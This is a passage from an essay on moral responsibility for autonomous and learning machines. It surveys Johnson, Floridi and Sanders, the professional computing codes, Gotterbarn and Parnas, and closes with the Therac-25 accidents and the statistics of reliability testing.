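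When the mine explodes, its designer and the soldiers are far away and may be dead, and none of them intended to kill this child. Johnson still rejects the claim that the mine acted autonomously, as well as the claim that the explosion was just a physical process, like a rock falling. People arranged for the mine to work without them. The designer made it explode under any pressure above a certain level, whatever the source, and the soldiers chose the field. It still served the purpose they had given it long after they had stopped thinking about it.

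The example also shows why Johnson wants to evaluate the artifact as well as the people. A mine that disarms itself after a month is morally different from this one, even though nobody would praise or blame either mine. Someone who looked only at the soldiers' intentions would miss that difference. Criticizing the device on moral grounds is also useful because it gives the designer something to change.

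The triad explains the child's death, but blame also depends on foresight, since Johnson accepts that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. This principle does not excuse the people who designed or buried the mine, because they could have known that a mine triggered by any weight above a threshold cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü object that Johnson, like others who deny that machines can be responsible, treats the intelligent machine as an isolated entity rather than as part of a larger network of people and machines over which responsibility is distributed. This criticism is hard to sustain against Johnson's 2006 paper, which describes computer systems as components of *socio-technical systems*, or combinations of artifacts, social practices, relationships and knowledge. She even calls the artifact on its own an abstraction,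 made by mentally separating an object from the activities that give it a function. Since she and her critics both place the machine in a network, their disagreement is about whether a machine within it can hold a share of the responsibility, as Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü's notion of functional responsibility allows.

Johnson says that designer, artifact and user "acted as one", which could suggest that they form a single agent and that perhaps each part, including the machine, bears some of the responsibility. Some philosophers argue that people and robots can form such hybrid agents. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that they cannot, and that if robots are unable to be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. Johnson avoids the problem by comparing the artifact to a prosthetic. An artificial leg is part of how its owner walks, and it may be well or badly made, but it does not share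 the blame if she walks away with a stolen purse.

### Moral agents that nobody blames

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, then at Oxford, hold the main opposing view. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they separate moral agency and responsibility, which Johnson keeps together. They argue that something can be a moral agent, able to do good or evil, without free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call this "mind-less morality".

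In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction* at which one describes it, meaning the set of features one has chosen to observe. At a given level, an agent is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus), and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

A student watching a delivery robot on the pavement might see it stop when someone steps in front of it, set off again unprompted, and start slowing down at a corner where it has had several near misses. At the student's level of abstraction, the robot is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An engineer reading the source code may see a fixed rule that takes the number of past near misses as an input. At her level, the rules have not changed, so the robot is not adaptable and does not count as an agent. Floridi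 and Sanders do not think either observer is mistaken.

Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on the features observed. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is that the robot never strikes a pedestrian. If Trudy Perez's account of her fall is correct, the robot that hit her is evil at this level of abstraction, but this doesn't imply that it meant harm or deserves blame. They accept that their approach greatly extends the class of moral agents, and they present this as its main drawback. They count it as a benefit that animals and organizations can also qualify without any inquiry into their minds.

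Their approach separates holding an agent to account from blaming it. People can identify a machine as the source of an evil, then modify or remove it, without first deciding whether it has a mind. This is a sensible way to treat a dangerous machine, but it may not require the vocabulary of moral agency, since people withdraw faulty kettles from sale without calling them evil. The threshold is also very strict. Taken literally, a robot that has bumped into one person in a million trips fails it, as does a robot that runs people over every day. A more lenient threshold is possible, but a person would have to choose it.

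Johnson replies that some levels of abstraction are irrelevant to moral agency. She accepts that any description of a computer leaves something out, and that different descriptions suit different purposes. But a description that omits the people who designed and deployed the machine can't be used to ask who is responsible. A description of the landmine purely in terms of pressure and explosive would omit the soldier in the same way.

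Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, develop this into a direct answer to Floridi and Sanders. They argue that discussions of responsibility should describe computer systems in ways that keep them tied to the people who make and use them. On their view, calling a system autonomous is only one of several ways to describe it, and the choice affects who has to answer for what it does. "The robot reversed into a pedestrian" and "Starship operated a robot that reversed into a pedestrian" could both be true of the same event, but only the second names somebody who can be asked for an explanation.

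The word "autonomous" can mislead people because it has several meanings. Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, write that some computer scientists use it for any high degree of automation, and others for a machine's ability to find its way around using a model of its surroundings. In moral philosophy, it has to do with free will. They give the example of military drones that people call autonomous because they can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by themselves, which is very different from choosing whom to attack. Such a drone may still need an operator to watch it in irregular conditions, and anyone who infers from the word that nobody is in charge has confused two of these meanings.

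In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) also reply to Floridi and Sanders on their own terms, by comparing the level of abstraction at which a user sees a machine with the level at which its designer sees it. They imagine a machine governed by a table of instructions. If the machine cannot modify the table, the designer sees a fixed table whatever the user sees, and they conclude that the machine is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility. If the machine can rewrite the whole table, it satisfies Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but they argue that the designer still retains "strong" moral responsibility. By changing "full" to "strong", they seem to concede that a machine's ability to rewrite itself makes some difference to its designer's responsibility, though not enough to excuse the designer.

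Johnson's disputed premise is that moral agency requires a freely formed intention to act. Floridi and Sanders can accept that computers lack mental states and that designers and users give machines their purposes, but they deny that this affects whether a machine is a moral agent. On the more common view, which *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats as comparatively uncontroversial, being a moral agent means being accountable, in the sense of morally responsible, for one's behavior. Anyone who uses the term this way will find the idea of a moral agent without responsibility contradictory and will side with Johnson.

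The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define a word. Floridi and Sanders do not say that machines deserve blame, and their definition allows people to blame a machine's makers, so they could accept the responsibility claim as it stands.

Johnson also has a practical worry. She thinks it is dangerous to call computers independent moral agents, because this separates what they do from what people do and encourages the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own that nobody can influence. People who believe that are less likely to intervene. Moor's example of the company spokesman who blames a computer for the layoffs shows what this danger might look like. This is a reason to avoid the label, but it does not show that the label is false. Calling one party an agent also does not always excuse another, since parents answer for much of what their children do even though everyone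 regards the children as agents of a sort. Whether people blame engineers less after hearing a machine described as an agent is an empirical question for psychologists.

### Answerable without full control

Even if Johnson is right that machines are never responsible, it does not follow that people are, since the people behind a learning machine may lack the necessary knowledge and control. Hakli and Mäkelä open their article with this worry. Johnson therefore needs a separate argument that people are responsible. If she demands anywhere that engineers keep full control, one would expect her to do so in this argument.

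Her test case is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one it finds. It learns which technique works best on each kind of machine, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it works. Johnson argues that their relationship to its effects is still the same as in the case of the landmine, because even when the program learns, "it learns as it was programmed to learn". Samuel had given Wiener much the same answer in 1960, but Johnson adds that, since the designer and the user cannot foresee what the program will do, they are engaging in risky behavior and ought to be careful about what they release into the world.

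So a lack of foresight, which usually excuses people, becomes a reason to blame them. This makes sense. A man who fires a rifle into thick fog can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know whom he would hit, because he was aware of that when he fired.

The worm is an easy case because its purpose is harmful. In a harder case, a hospital buys a well-tested robot to carry supplies, and after months of learning the robot injures a patient in a way that no competent engineer would have predicted. Releasing any artifact carries some risk, and the people who released the robot may have judged this risk sensibly. By Johnson's own principle about unforeseeable consequences, they do not deserve blame for the injury. If her claim that their ignorance "makes no difference" is about blame, it is too strong.

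Johnson's claim that responsibility stays with people is easier to defend if being responsible means having to answer for what happened. People who are answerable for an accident must explain how it happened and why it was reasonable to use the machine, and they must act to prevent another one. They can do all of that and turn out to be blameless. The hospital and the manufacturer are clearly answerable for the supply robot in this sense, however little they could predict about it.

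Johnson and Noorman come closest to saying this outright. They adopt the principle that humans are responsible for what artificial agents do, but explicitly deny that humans will always be in control. They write that people will understand at some level how learning machines work, but will not be able to control them directly or fully predict what they will do in specific circumstances. They think the important questions are then whether a machine is reliable and safe enough for its task, and that people decide this. They approvingly quote Mamdani and Pitt, who say that the owner of software that acts on her behalf does not have to approve each action, but takes responsibility for everything the software might do while acting for her.

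Johnson's position differs from the control claim. She requires that people decide what to build and when to release it, and that they remain answerable for those decisions. She can accept everything Wiener said about the speed of machines and still hold this position.

Johnson still thinks control matters. In the drone example, she and Noorman say that an operator who has to watch the aircraft must be continuously aware of its status and able to understand it. It would be unfair to give someone responsibility without the means to exercise it. They also want developers to settle who will be responsible for what early in a technology's development, partly because this makes it less likely that anyone will deploy machines that defy human control. They suggest, for example, building recorders into vehicles so that investigators can reconstruct an accident and decide who is accountable.

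On this approach, each person needs control over only her own part of the system. Johnson and Noorman describe a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver remote medical care. Engineers have to make sure that it works as specified and poses no danger to people. The hospital has to train the people who operate and maintain it. Those who buy it have to check that it will not conflict with the hospital's other procedures. If the robot blocks a corridor during an emergency, at least three groups of people can be questioned. Johnson's triad does not provide a way to divide the responsibility among them, and each group may be able to show that it did its job properly. This is the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contributed a little to an outcome that it is hard to find anyone responsible for it.

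Johnson and Noorman accept that people might one day release machines for which no human can fairly be held responsible, but they insist that this would result from human decisions, not from the complexity of the technology. Johnson returned in 2015 to the argument that such machines are coming. Their principle that responsibility lies with human beings is therefore partly a rule about what to build. Engineers and their employers should not put a machine to work until they have settled who will be responsible for it. This rule permits many machines that a demand for full control would keep out of use, including the hospital robot. It would still rule out a machine whose makers, owners and operators had each made arrangements that let them say someone else was responsible.

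## What computing professionals are asked to do: Mitcham, Bynum and Rogerson, and the codes

An engineer who accepts Johnson's rule still has to know what her responsibility requires while she designs, tests and releases a machine. The remaining two works on Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü's list, an article by the philosopher Carl Mitcham and a collection edited by Terrell Bynum and Simon Rogerson, deal mostly with what professionals should consider and whom they should serve. The professional codes turn some of this into duties specific enough for others to check.

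### Mitcham's duty to take more into account

*Computers, Information and Ethics* (Mitcham, 1995) reviews the issues and literature of computer ethics. An editorial note introduces the article as a bibliographic survey for people starting research or planning a course. In brisk annotations, Mitcham calls Johnson's 1994 textbook the best available and describes an encyclopedia entry on software engineering ethics by the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn as "long winded and not particularly insightful". According to the note, Mitcham will survey other fields, including engineering ethics, in later installments. Evidently he and the journal regarded engineering ethics as a different subject from computer ethics, which makes the article an odd choice to represent engineering ethics within computing.

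Mitcham gives his own view in an essay for BBVA OpenMind. He argues that traditional artisans could rely on their senses and on what others remembered of past accidents. Modern engineers work with forces and materials that they can only measure and calculate, so their moral thinking has to become more deliberate too. As their power grows, they have to respond to more factors, a duty he calls *plus respicere*, roughly "to take more into account". Thomas Edison learned a version of it when he invented an electric vote counter for a state legislature and found that the legislators preferred the old method. He resolved to ask likely users what they wanted before he invented anything else for them. Unlike the pedestrians around a delivery robot, Edison's users could decline his device.

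Mitcham thinks engineers need such a duty partly because their profession has no ideal comparable to health in medicine or justice in law. The first engineers were soldiers who built catapults and battering rams and owed obedience to their superiors. In the early twentieth century, some American engineers proposed efficiency as their ideal. Mitcham objects that efficiency depends on what one counts as an input and an output. From the late 1940s, American codes made the public's safety, health and welfare paramount, but Mitcham notes that engineers often had little expert knowledge of them.

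An engineer under such a code has to learn things that her training did not cover, and it is hard to say when she has learned enough. The American engineer Frank Collins, whom Mitcham quotes, took a narrower view in 1973. He thought engineers had only special responsibilities, which they could exercise in their daily work, through their technical societies, and by bringing their expertise to public debate. Mitcham's duty has no such boundary, because a critic can always ask about a consequence of a design that the engineer has not considered.

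But taking a consequence into account does not require controlling it. A designer who realizes that children will climb on a delivery robot can make it stop when they do, even if she cannot keep them off it. An engineer can therefore fulfill Mitcham's duty even if she cannot fully control the machine.

Kaplan-Leiserson (2015), in *Designing the Future*, describes a 2014 article in which Mitcham calls engineers the "unacknowledged legislators" of the world, because what they build affects how people live as much as politicians' laws do. He asks whether anyone would think it appropriate for legislators to pass such laws without reflecting on them. The comparison also supports giving people a say in the designs they live with. Voters can remove even a thoughtful legislator, but people usually have no say in an engineer's design. Mitcham also addresses nonengineers, suggesting that all citizens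 of a technological society may have become engineers in some sense, with responsibilities for public safety. If so, everyone has the duty to take more into account, and that duty gives little guidance on what a programmer in particular has to do.

### Bynum and Rogerson's textbook

*Computer Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (Bynum and Rogerson 2003, dated 2004 by Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü) collects articles by many authors, cases for students to analyze, and six professional codes. The contributors do not share a doctrine. For example, Johnson writes on property rights in software, and the programmer Richard Stallman argues that software should be free. In the opening chapter, Moor writes that he is "not sure it is possible to completely control" the computer revolution, though people can influence how it develops. He means the spread of computing through society, not any single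 machine, but this is still a surprising way to open a book that supposedly represents the hope of full control.

Bynum and Rogerson discuss what professionals owe employers, clients, users, colleagues and society, and warn that loyalty to an employer or colleague can lead to unethical behavior. They also compare three models of how a professional should deal with a client. On the agency model, the professional does what the client orders. On the paternalistic model, she decides what is best for the client. Bynum and Rogerson consider both a poor basis for the relationship. On the fiduciary model, the client makes the important decisions but has to trust the professional's knowledge, so she must explain the options and risks honestly. If a client wanted to remove the remote operators from a fleet of robots, an agent would comply and a paternalist might refuse outright. A fiduciary would first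 explain to the client what the operators have been preventing.

They also teach a method for analyzing cases, which Bynum sets out in a chapter of his own. According to Gotterbarn's *Ethical Decisions*, the method starts from a set of core values, takes virtue ethics as its model, and has the analyst consider alternative actions and their consequences. Bynum (2006) describes his university course in *Computer Ethics*. In one example of the work he expected, students analyze the failure of the London Ambulance Service's computerized dispatch system. They describe the case, identify the ethical issues, use the software engineering code to explain what went wrong, and recommend how to prevent similar problems.

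In one of Rogerson's invented cases, the McAdams lose the house they want to buy because a credit-rating company has confused Julian McAdam with another man of the same name and date of birth. Complaints about such errors have been increasing, so Pam Chad, the head of information systems, proposes giving everyone in the database a unique identifier. The company's cost-benefit analysis shows no clear financial gain, and the vice president refuses to pay for the work. An analyst would probably object that the company is weighing its own money against other people's losses. The software engineering code requires engineers to be careful to use only accurate data, and Chad's employer is knowingly using data that will sometimes be wrong. The analyst would recommend approving her proposal.

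Gotterbarn thinks the method requires people to compare alternative actions without showing them how to identify what matters in a situation, and this criticism applies to Chad's case. The case involves at least three separate problems: the database confuses people, corrections may come too late, and other companies may go on distributing the error. Once she has separated these problems, she might propose a cheap automatic warning whenever two people share a name and a birthday, which would catch many of the mistakes without rebuilding the database. Gotterbarn recommends *line drawing* as a preliminary step, a technique from engineering ethics in which the analyst compares a case, feature by feature, with clear examples of right and wrong conduct.

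### How practitioners sidestep responsibility

Gotterbarn wrote more about professional responsibility than most of the book's contributors. He co-authored the 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, and led the team that wrote the 1999 software engineering code. The book reprints his article *Informatics and Professional Responsibility* (Gotterbarn, 2001), in which he complains that computing had developed rapidly while its practitioners' idea of responsibility had hardly changed.

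He lists the excuses programmers make for errors. They speak of finding a "bug", as if nobody had put it there, and of "computer error". They blame the client for failing to specify what was really needed. If the specification was precise, they point out that nobody can prove a program free of errors, and as a last resort they say that complex systems are bound to fail. In the summer of 1991 an error in a signaling program caused a major telephone outage in the United States. The program had several million lines, so its programmers could have blamed complexity. But someone had changed three of those lines, and nobody had tested the change because it seemed too small to matter.

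Gotterbarn traces the excuses to two mistakes. One is to treat programming as ethically neutral, like solving a crossword. He describes a programmer who had to write software to move a heavy X-ray device up and down a pole to fixed positions, which it did accurately. At the hospital, a technician told a patient to get off the table and then sent the device to table-top height. The patient had not heard, and the device crushed him to death. Gotterbarn suggests that if the programmer had thought about the people around the machine, he might have required an extra confirmation before it moved that low.

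The X-ray machine shows that control over a machine's movements can be of little value. It was not autonomous, did not learn, and went exactly where the technician sent it. But the programmer lacked the broader attention that Mitcham asks for.

In another of Gotterbarn's real cases, a defense contractor built a shoulder-held missile launcher that had to destroy a certain type of helicopter at 1,000 yards with 97% efficiency. The launcher did better than that, but a software error sometimes made it overheat and kill the person holding it. When the government withheld the final payment, the company sued, arguing that the launcher complied fully with the specification.

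The other mistake is to treat responsibility as a malpractice suit does, as a search for the person whose act led directly to the harm. Gotterbarn invents a case about an accounting system for the government of "NewLand". Joanne designs the input screens. They contain every field the contract requires, but in a different order from the paper forms, so the clerks have to jump between screens to enter a single form. The clerks complain, and the government returns to its old, wasteful system. The first impulse is to blame Joanne, but she can truthfully reply that Fred, her employer, should have learned how the clerks worked, and that Jim, the client's manager, should have involved them. Gotterbarn finds it absurd that people can list everyone's failures and then conclude that nobody is responsible.

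Gotterbarn proposes *positive responsibility*, which he takes from the philosopher John Ladd. It requires people to have regard for how their actions affect others, whether or not anyone is looking for someone to blame. It does not require a single culprit or a direct cause, so Joanne and Fred can both be responsible. Fred is more responsible because he knew that Jim had only limited knowledge of the system. Positive responsibility also applies to the future: after the failure in NewLand, Fred has to prevent similar ones. Gotterbarn wants professionals to go further. A plumber has to make sure that the pipes do not injure anyone, but a computing professional should also tell clients how a new system might harm their business or their quality of life.

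Stieb (2008), in *A critique of positive responsibility in computing*, objects that positive responsibility is difficult to apply and that it confuses efficient engineering with morally good engineering. He also argues that what society needs is debatable, and that nobody has the authority to impose an answer. This is a fair criticism of some of what Gotterbarn says about NewLand. Gotterbarn thinks the computing professional has an obligation to persuade senior management to bring back the new accounting system, partly for the taxpayers' sake. Fred's company would presumably earn money from that, and it is not obviously his place to decide how NewLand should do its accounts. The objection is much weaker in the X-ray case, because it is clear without a theory of social needs that the machine should not crush patients.

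### Duties that someone can check

A professional code is useful here if it states what a person must do in terms that others can verify. Under the software engineering code, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specification and passes appropriate tests. They should also disclose dangers to the appropriate people. Section 2.5 of the ACM's current code, from 2018, goes further. Professionals should thoroughly evaluate computer systems and their risks, taking extraordinary care with systems that use machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it.

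Keith Miller's committee drafted "Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts: The Rules", which has only five rules. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, quote all five and argue that the rules give designers of autonomous vehicles more specific guidance than codes of ethics do. Rule 1, which Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü quote, covers responsibility for an artifact and its foreseeable effects. Rule 2 covers shared work, and Rule 3 makes people responsible for artifacts they knowingly use. Rule 4 requires a reasonable effort to take into account the sociotechnical system around an artifact. Rule 5 forbids deceiving users.

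The table presents some of these provisions as duties, with examples of evidence an investigator might ask for. The examples are not part of the codes.

| Duty | Source | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve software only with good grounds for believing it safe | Software engineering code, 1.03 | Who approved the release, and which test results they had seen |
| Report dangers to someone who can act on them | Software engineering code, 1.04; ACM code, 2.5 | A dated report, and what the person who received it did |
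| Reassess unpredictable risks during use, or do not deploy | ACM code, 2.5 | The dates of each reassessment, and who had the power to withdraw the system |
| Make a reasonable effort to understand the surroundings | The Rules, Rule 4 | Whether the designers watched future users at work |
| Do not deceive users about the artifact or its foreseeable effects | The Rules, Rule 5 | Whether the advertising agrees with the company's own findings |

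Of these provisions, Section 2.5 comes closest to the control claim, since it would keep some unpredictable systems out of use. But it also allows professionals to deploy a system whose risks they cannot predict, provided they keep reassessing it. That makes sense only if somebody can act on what the reassessment finds. The section therefore requires people to keep the power to withdraw a system, but not to control each thing it does. Moor's argument for locking passengers out of the controls also left the power to withdraw the system intact. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as "frequent" reassessment. A yearly review may be enough for a program that changes slowly, but it would do little about one that can cause serious harm within a day of learning something new.

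The Rules are also less precise than they look. Borenstein, Miller and Joseph Herkert acknowledge that people will disagree about what a designer can reasonably foresee. They also see a problem with "knowingly" in Rule 3, because passengers in a self-driving car may not know when or how to intervene, especially in a crisis. As a check beyond designers' own consciences, they want each company to show in monitored trials, before it deploys its cars, that the cars will not make the roads less safe, much as drug companies have to show that a drug is safe before they sell it.

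### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, according to *The Moral Responsibility of Engineers*. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing. Her *Computing and Accountability* (1994) describes four barriers to holding anyone accountable when a computer system does harm: many hands build the system, people accept bugs as a fact of life, they blame the computer for human mistakes, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

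Nissenbaum thought the loss of accountability was avoidable. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose failures killed several patients. By Gotterbarn's account, an investigation found bad software engineering practices but concluded that too many people were involved for anyone to assign responsibility. Nissenbaum warned that giving up on blame in complex cases in effect means accepting "agentless mishaps".

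The Rules are most effective against the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Under them, only people bear responsibility, so "the computer did it" is never a complete answer. The people who designed and deployed the system have to answer for its foreseeable effects.

Rule 2 concerns the problem of many hands. It states that responsibility is "not a zero-sum game", so one person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people join the work. This is plausible for blame. If two people roll a boulder onto a road, neither can halve her guilt by blaming the other. Compensation, however, can be divided between two companies that owe a victim money. Other people's involvement can also change what an engineer ought to do. If Joanne knows that a competent colleague is testing her screens with the clerks, she can reasonably spend less time on this herself. The word "simply" in Rule 2 leaves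 room for that, as long as her reason for doing less is not just the number of people on the project.

However, Rule 2 also limits each person's responsibility to effects that she could reasonably foresee, and on a large project each person may be able to foresee very little. Whitbeck's hospital patient, for example, died because of a combination of devices. If none of the designers could reasonably have foreseen that combination, none of them is responsible for the death under Rule 2. Rule 4 narrows this gap, because people can't plead ignorance of an artifact's surroundings if they haven't made a reasonable effort to understand them. Joanne never asked to see the clerks' forms, so she fails Rule 4 even if she didn't know that the forms were in a different order. But engineers can all make a reasonable effort and still miss something. Under the Rules, nobody would then be to blame for the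 harm, and that may be right.

Even where several people could have foreseen the harm, The Rules do not say who has to do what. Borenstein and his colleagues note that many designers of a self-driving car will be anonymous to the public and perhaps even to each other. Holding each of 400 anonymous people fully responsible is little help to an injured pedestrian, who needs to know whom to ask. The company needs to have decided who that is before the accident, as Johnson and Noorman recommended for new technologies in general.

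Whether a bug was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Nobody foresaw the particular error in the telephone program, but any experienced programmer could have foreseen that a change to the program might contain one. Rule 1 covers "foreseeable effects" but does not define how specific the foresight has to be. A general expectation of bugs seems enough to make somebody responsible for testing the change and for limiting the damage if it fails, but not enough to blame a careful team for every bug that remains.

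The Rules do little about the barrier Nissenbaum calls ownership without liability. A software company can accept that its engineers are morally responsible and still use the license to disclaim any duty to pay damages. Rule 5 forbids deceiving customers about the product, but an honest disclaimer doesn't do that. Nissenbaum wanted the law to address this by imposing strict liability for defective software sold to consumers.

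### Whether a code changes decisions

Gotterbarn claims that the disasters he describes clearly would not have happened if practitioners had understood and adopted the positive sense of professional responsibility. Even if he is right, there is evidence that showing practitioners a code is not enough to make them adopt this sense of responsibility.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill adapted an earlier experiment from behavioral ethics. They gave 11 short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked what they would do. The researchers instructed some participants to consider the ACM code in their decisions, compared them with a control group, and observed no effect.

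This is good evidence that reading a code does not change the decisions a developer makes soon afterwards, but weaker evidence that codes are useless. With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and answers to written scenarios may differ from what people do when a deadline is close. The experiment also concerned only guidance, while Bynum and Rogerson list inspiration, education, accountability and enforcement as further purposes of codes. Even if a code changes nobody's mind, an engineer who already thinks a release is unsafe may find it useful when she has to explain her refusal to a manager, and an investigator may use it afterwards to judge what she did.

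Relying on a code alone as a safeguard would still be unwise. A company that wants its engineers to reassess a system's risks will probably have more success if it schedules the reassessment and names the person who has to do it.

### Refusing to build a system

Pam Chad reported the danger she saw, and her employer overruled her. Rogerson's case ends there, but what an engineer should do next is an old question. In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George analyzed the Ford Pinto, whose badly placed fuel tank made rear-end collisions deadly. He argued that engineers should not in general have to challenge managers' decisions, especially when doing so could end their careers, and that regulators had the main responsibility for correcting such problems. Borenstein and his colleagues disagree. They point out that the Pinto met the safety standards of its time, which suggests that regulators may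 not act until people have died.

The computer scientist David Parnas did more than the codes usually ask. In 1985 he joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program to build a defense against nuclear missiles. He resigned that June and explained why in a series of short essays. Parnas had advised the US military for years, and his objections were technical rather than to weapons work as such. The software would have to distinguish missiles from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know for certain before the attack. It would run on a network of computers that the enemy might be destroying. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war. The battle would be so short that people would have little chance to intervene and none to correct the program. He concluded that the country could never trust such a system, and thought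 it would be unprofessional to take money for work that could not achieve its purpose.

The contractor that built the missile launcher treated the specification as the limit of its responsibility. Parnas asked whether anyone could build what the public was being promised, concluded that nobody could, and said so publicly. His argument resembles Wiener's from 1960, since both men feared machines that would finish their task before anyone could correct them. For the missile defense, Parnas took the restrictive view of control, that people should not build what they cannot test or correct in time. This does not commit him to the same restriction for a program that recommends airline flights, where people have time to correct a mistake.

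The same conduct probably cannot be a duty for everyone. Parnas was a consultant with a university post and an established reputation, so he had much less to lose by resigning than someone like Chad, who might lose her only income over an error that the vice president thinks too small to matter. It is reasonable to expect her to describe the danger in writing and to correct the vice president if he misdescribes it. Expecting her to resign would be reasonable only if the likely harm were much greater, or if staying meant taking part in it.

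The program continued after Parnas resigned, and in December 1985 the panel reported that the software was feasible if the designers divided the system into parts that could work with little central coordination. Both sides were experts, and both could claim to have evaluated the risks thoroughly, as section 2.5 of the ACM code would later require. The section does not specify who should decide when experts disagree about whether a system's risks are predictable. By publishing essays rather than resigning quietly, Parnas at least let people outside the panel examine his reasons.

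## Control before release: specification, proof and testing

Parnas refused to work on missile defense because nobody could establish, before a war, that the software would work. For most programs, engineers can learn a good deal in advance about whether they will work. They write a *specification*, a statement of what the program must do, and can sometimes prove mathematically that the program meets it. They also test the program by running it and checking the results.

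A specification for a delivery robot might include the rule that it must never reverse while someone is within two meters behind it. Engineers would have to prove that no combination of sensor readings makes the program break this rule, and they would test the robot by having people walk behind it. The robot could pass both checks and still hit a cyclist who was five meters away when it began to reverse, because the rule did not cover her. It could also hit someone its sensors missed, since the proof covered only how the program responds to the readings it gets, and the testers may never have tried the robot in heavy rain.

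### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, wrote down very little about what the software in its Therac-25 radiation machine had to do, and trusted the software because people had used it for a long time. The machine treated tumors with electrons or, for deeper tumors, X-rays. AECL had a commercial version ready in late 1982, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave a patient a massive overdose, killing some and seriously injuring others.

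The Therac-25's software took the operator's instructions, set up the machine, turned the beam on and off, and checked for faults. In the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks also guarded against faults. An *interlock* is a device that prevents a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25, so the patient's safety depended much more on the software.

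One person had written that program over several years, starting from code for an even older machine. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later complained that there appeared to be little documentation of the software's specification or of plans for testing it. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

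Several parts of the program ran at the same time and shared memory, with no reliable control over the order in which they used it. This can produce a *race condition*, in which the result depends on which part reaches the memory first. For example, one part might check a setting just before another part changes it, then continue with the old value. Such an error appears only when the timing is exactly wrong, so a machine can run for months without it. Leveson and Turner found that race conditions played an important role in the accidents.

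AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. They were right that software does not wear out, but an error present on the first day is still there years later. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number.

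Anyone who believed that figure had reason to doubt the patients. The first known victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a tremendous heat and told the technician that he had burned her, but he replied that this was impossible. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it, and told users that the machine was now safer. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose there was impossible. In March it told a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the same thing and suggested looking for an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the machine overdosed a second patient there, and a software error was discovered only after that. The sixth accident happened at Yakima in January 1987.

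Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting each error as people found it did not make the Therac-25 safe, because in complex software "there will always be another bug". They add that the Therac-20 contained the same error that led to the deaths in Tyler, but its interlocks had limited the consequences, and nobody knew about the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. They infer that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its software, and that code that has run harmlessly for years may be dangerous in a new machine.

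The interlocks on the Therac-20 gave its engineers some control over the machine without requiring them to foresee the error in its program. They only had to recognize a dangerous beam and make it physically difficult to produce. AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added similar hardware safeguards.

### How much testing is enough

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. Engineers can be 95% confident that a machine's failure rate is no higher than *r* if it runs without failing through a test that a machine with rate *r* would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The shortest such test satisfies e⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05, so *t* ≈ 3/*r*. The table shows what this means in practice.

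| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

By this arithmetic, even if the Therac-25 had run for all 2,700 hours without a failure, AECL could have been 95% confident only that it failed less often than about once in 900 hours. If the analysts meant 10⁻¹¹ as a rate per hour, confirming it with the same confidence would have required running a single machine for about 34 million years without a failure.

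Butler and Finelli (1993), two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out the consequences for aircraft and other life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. They calculate that just waiting for the first failure would take about 1.1 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines, and they note that engineers can rarely test more than ten because such systems are so expensive.

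Extrapolating from the bugs that testers had already removed did not save time when Butler and Finelli tried it with data on one program. The program failed on 98% of inputs after testers had removed one bug and on fewer than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough for the flight after they had removed 23, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs would be so rare.

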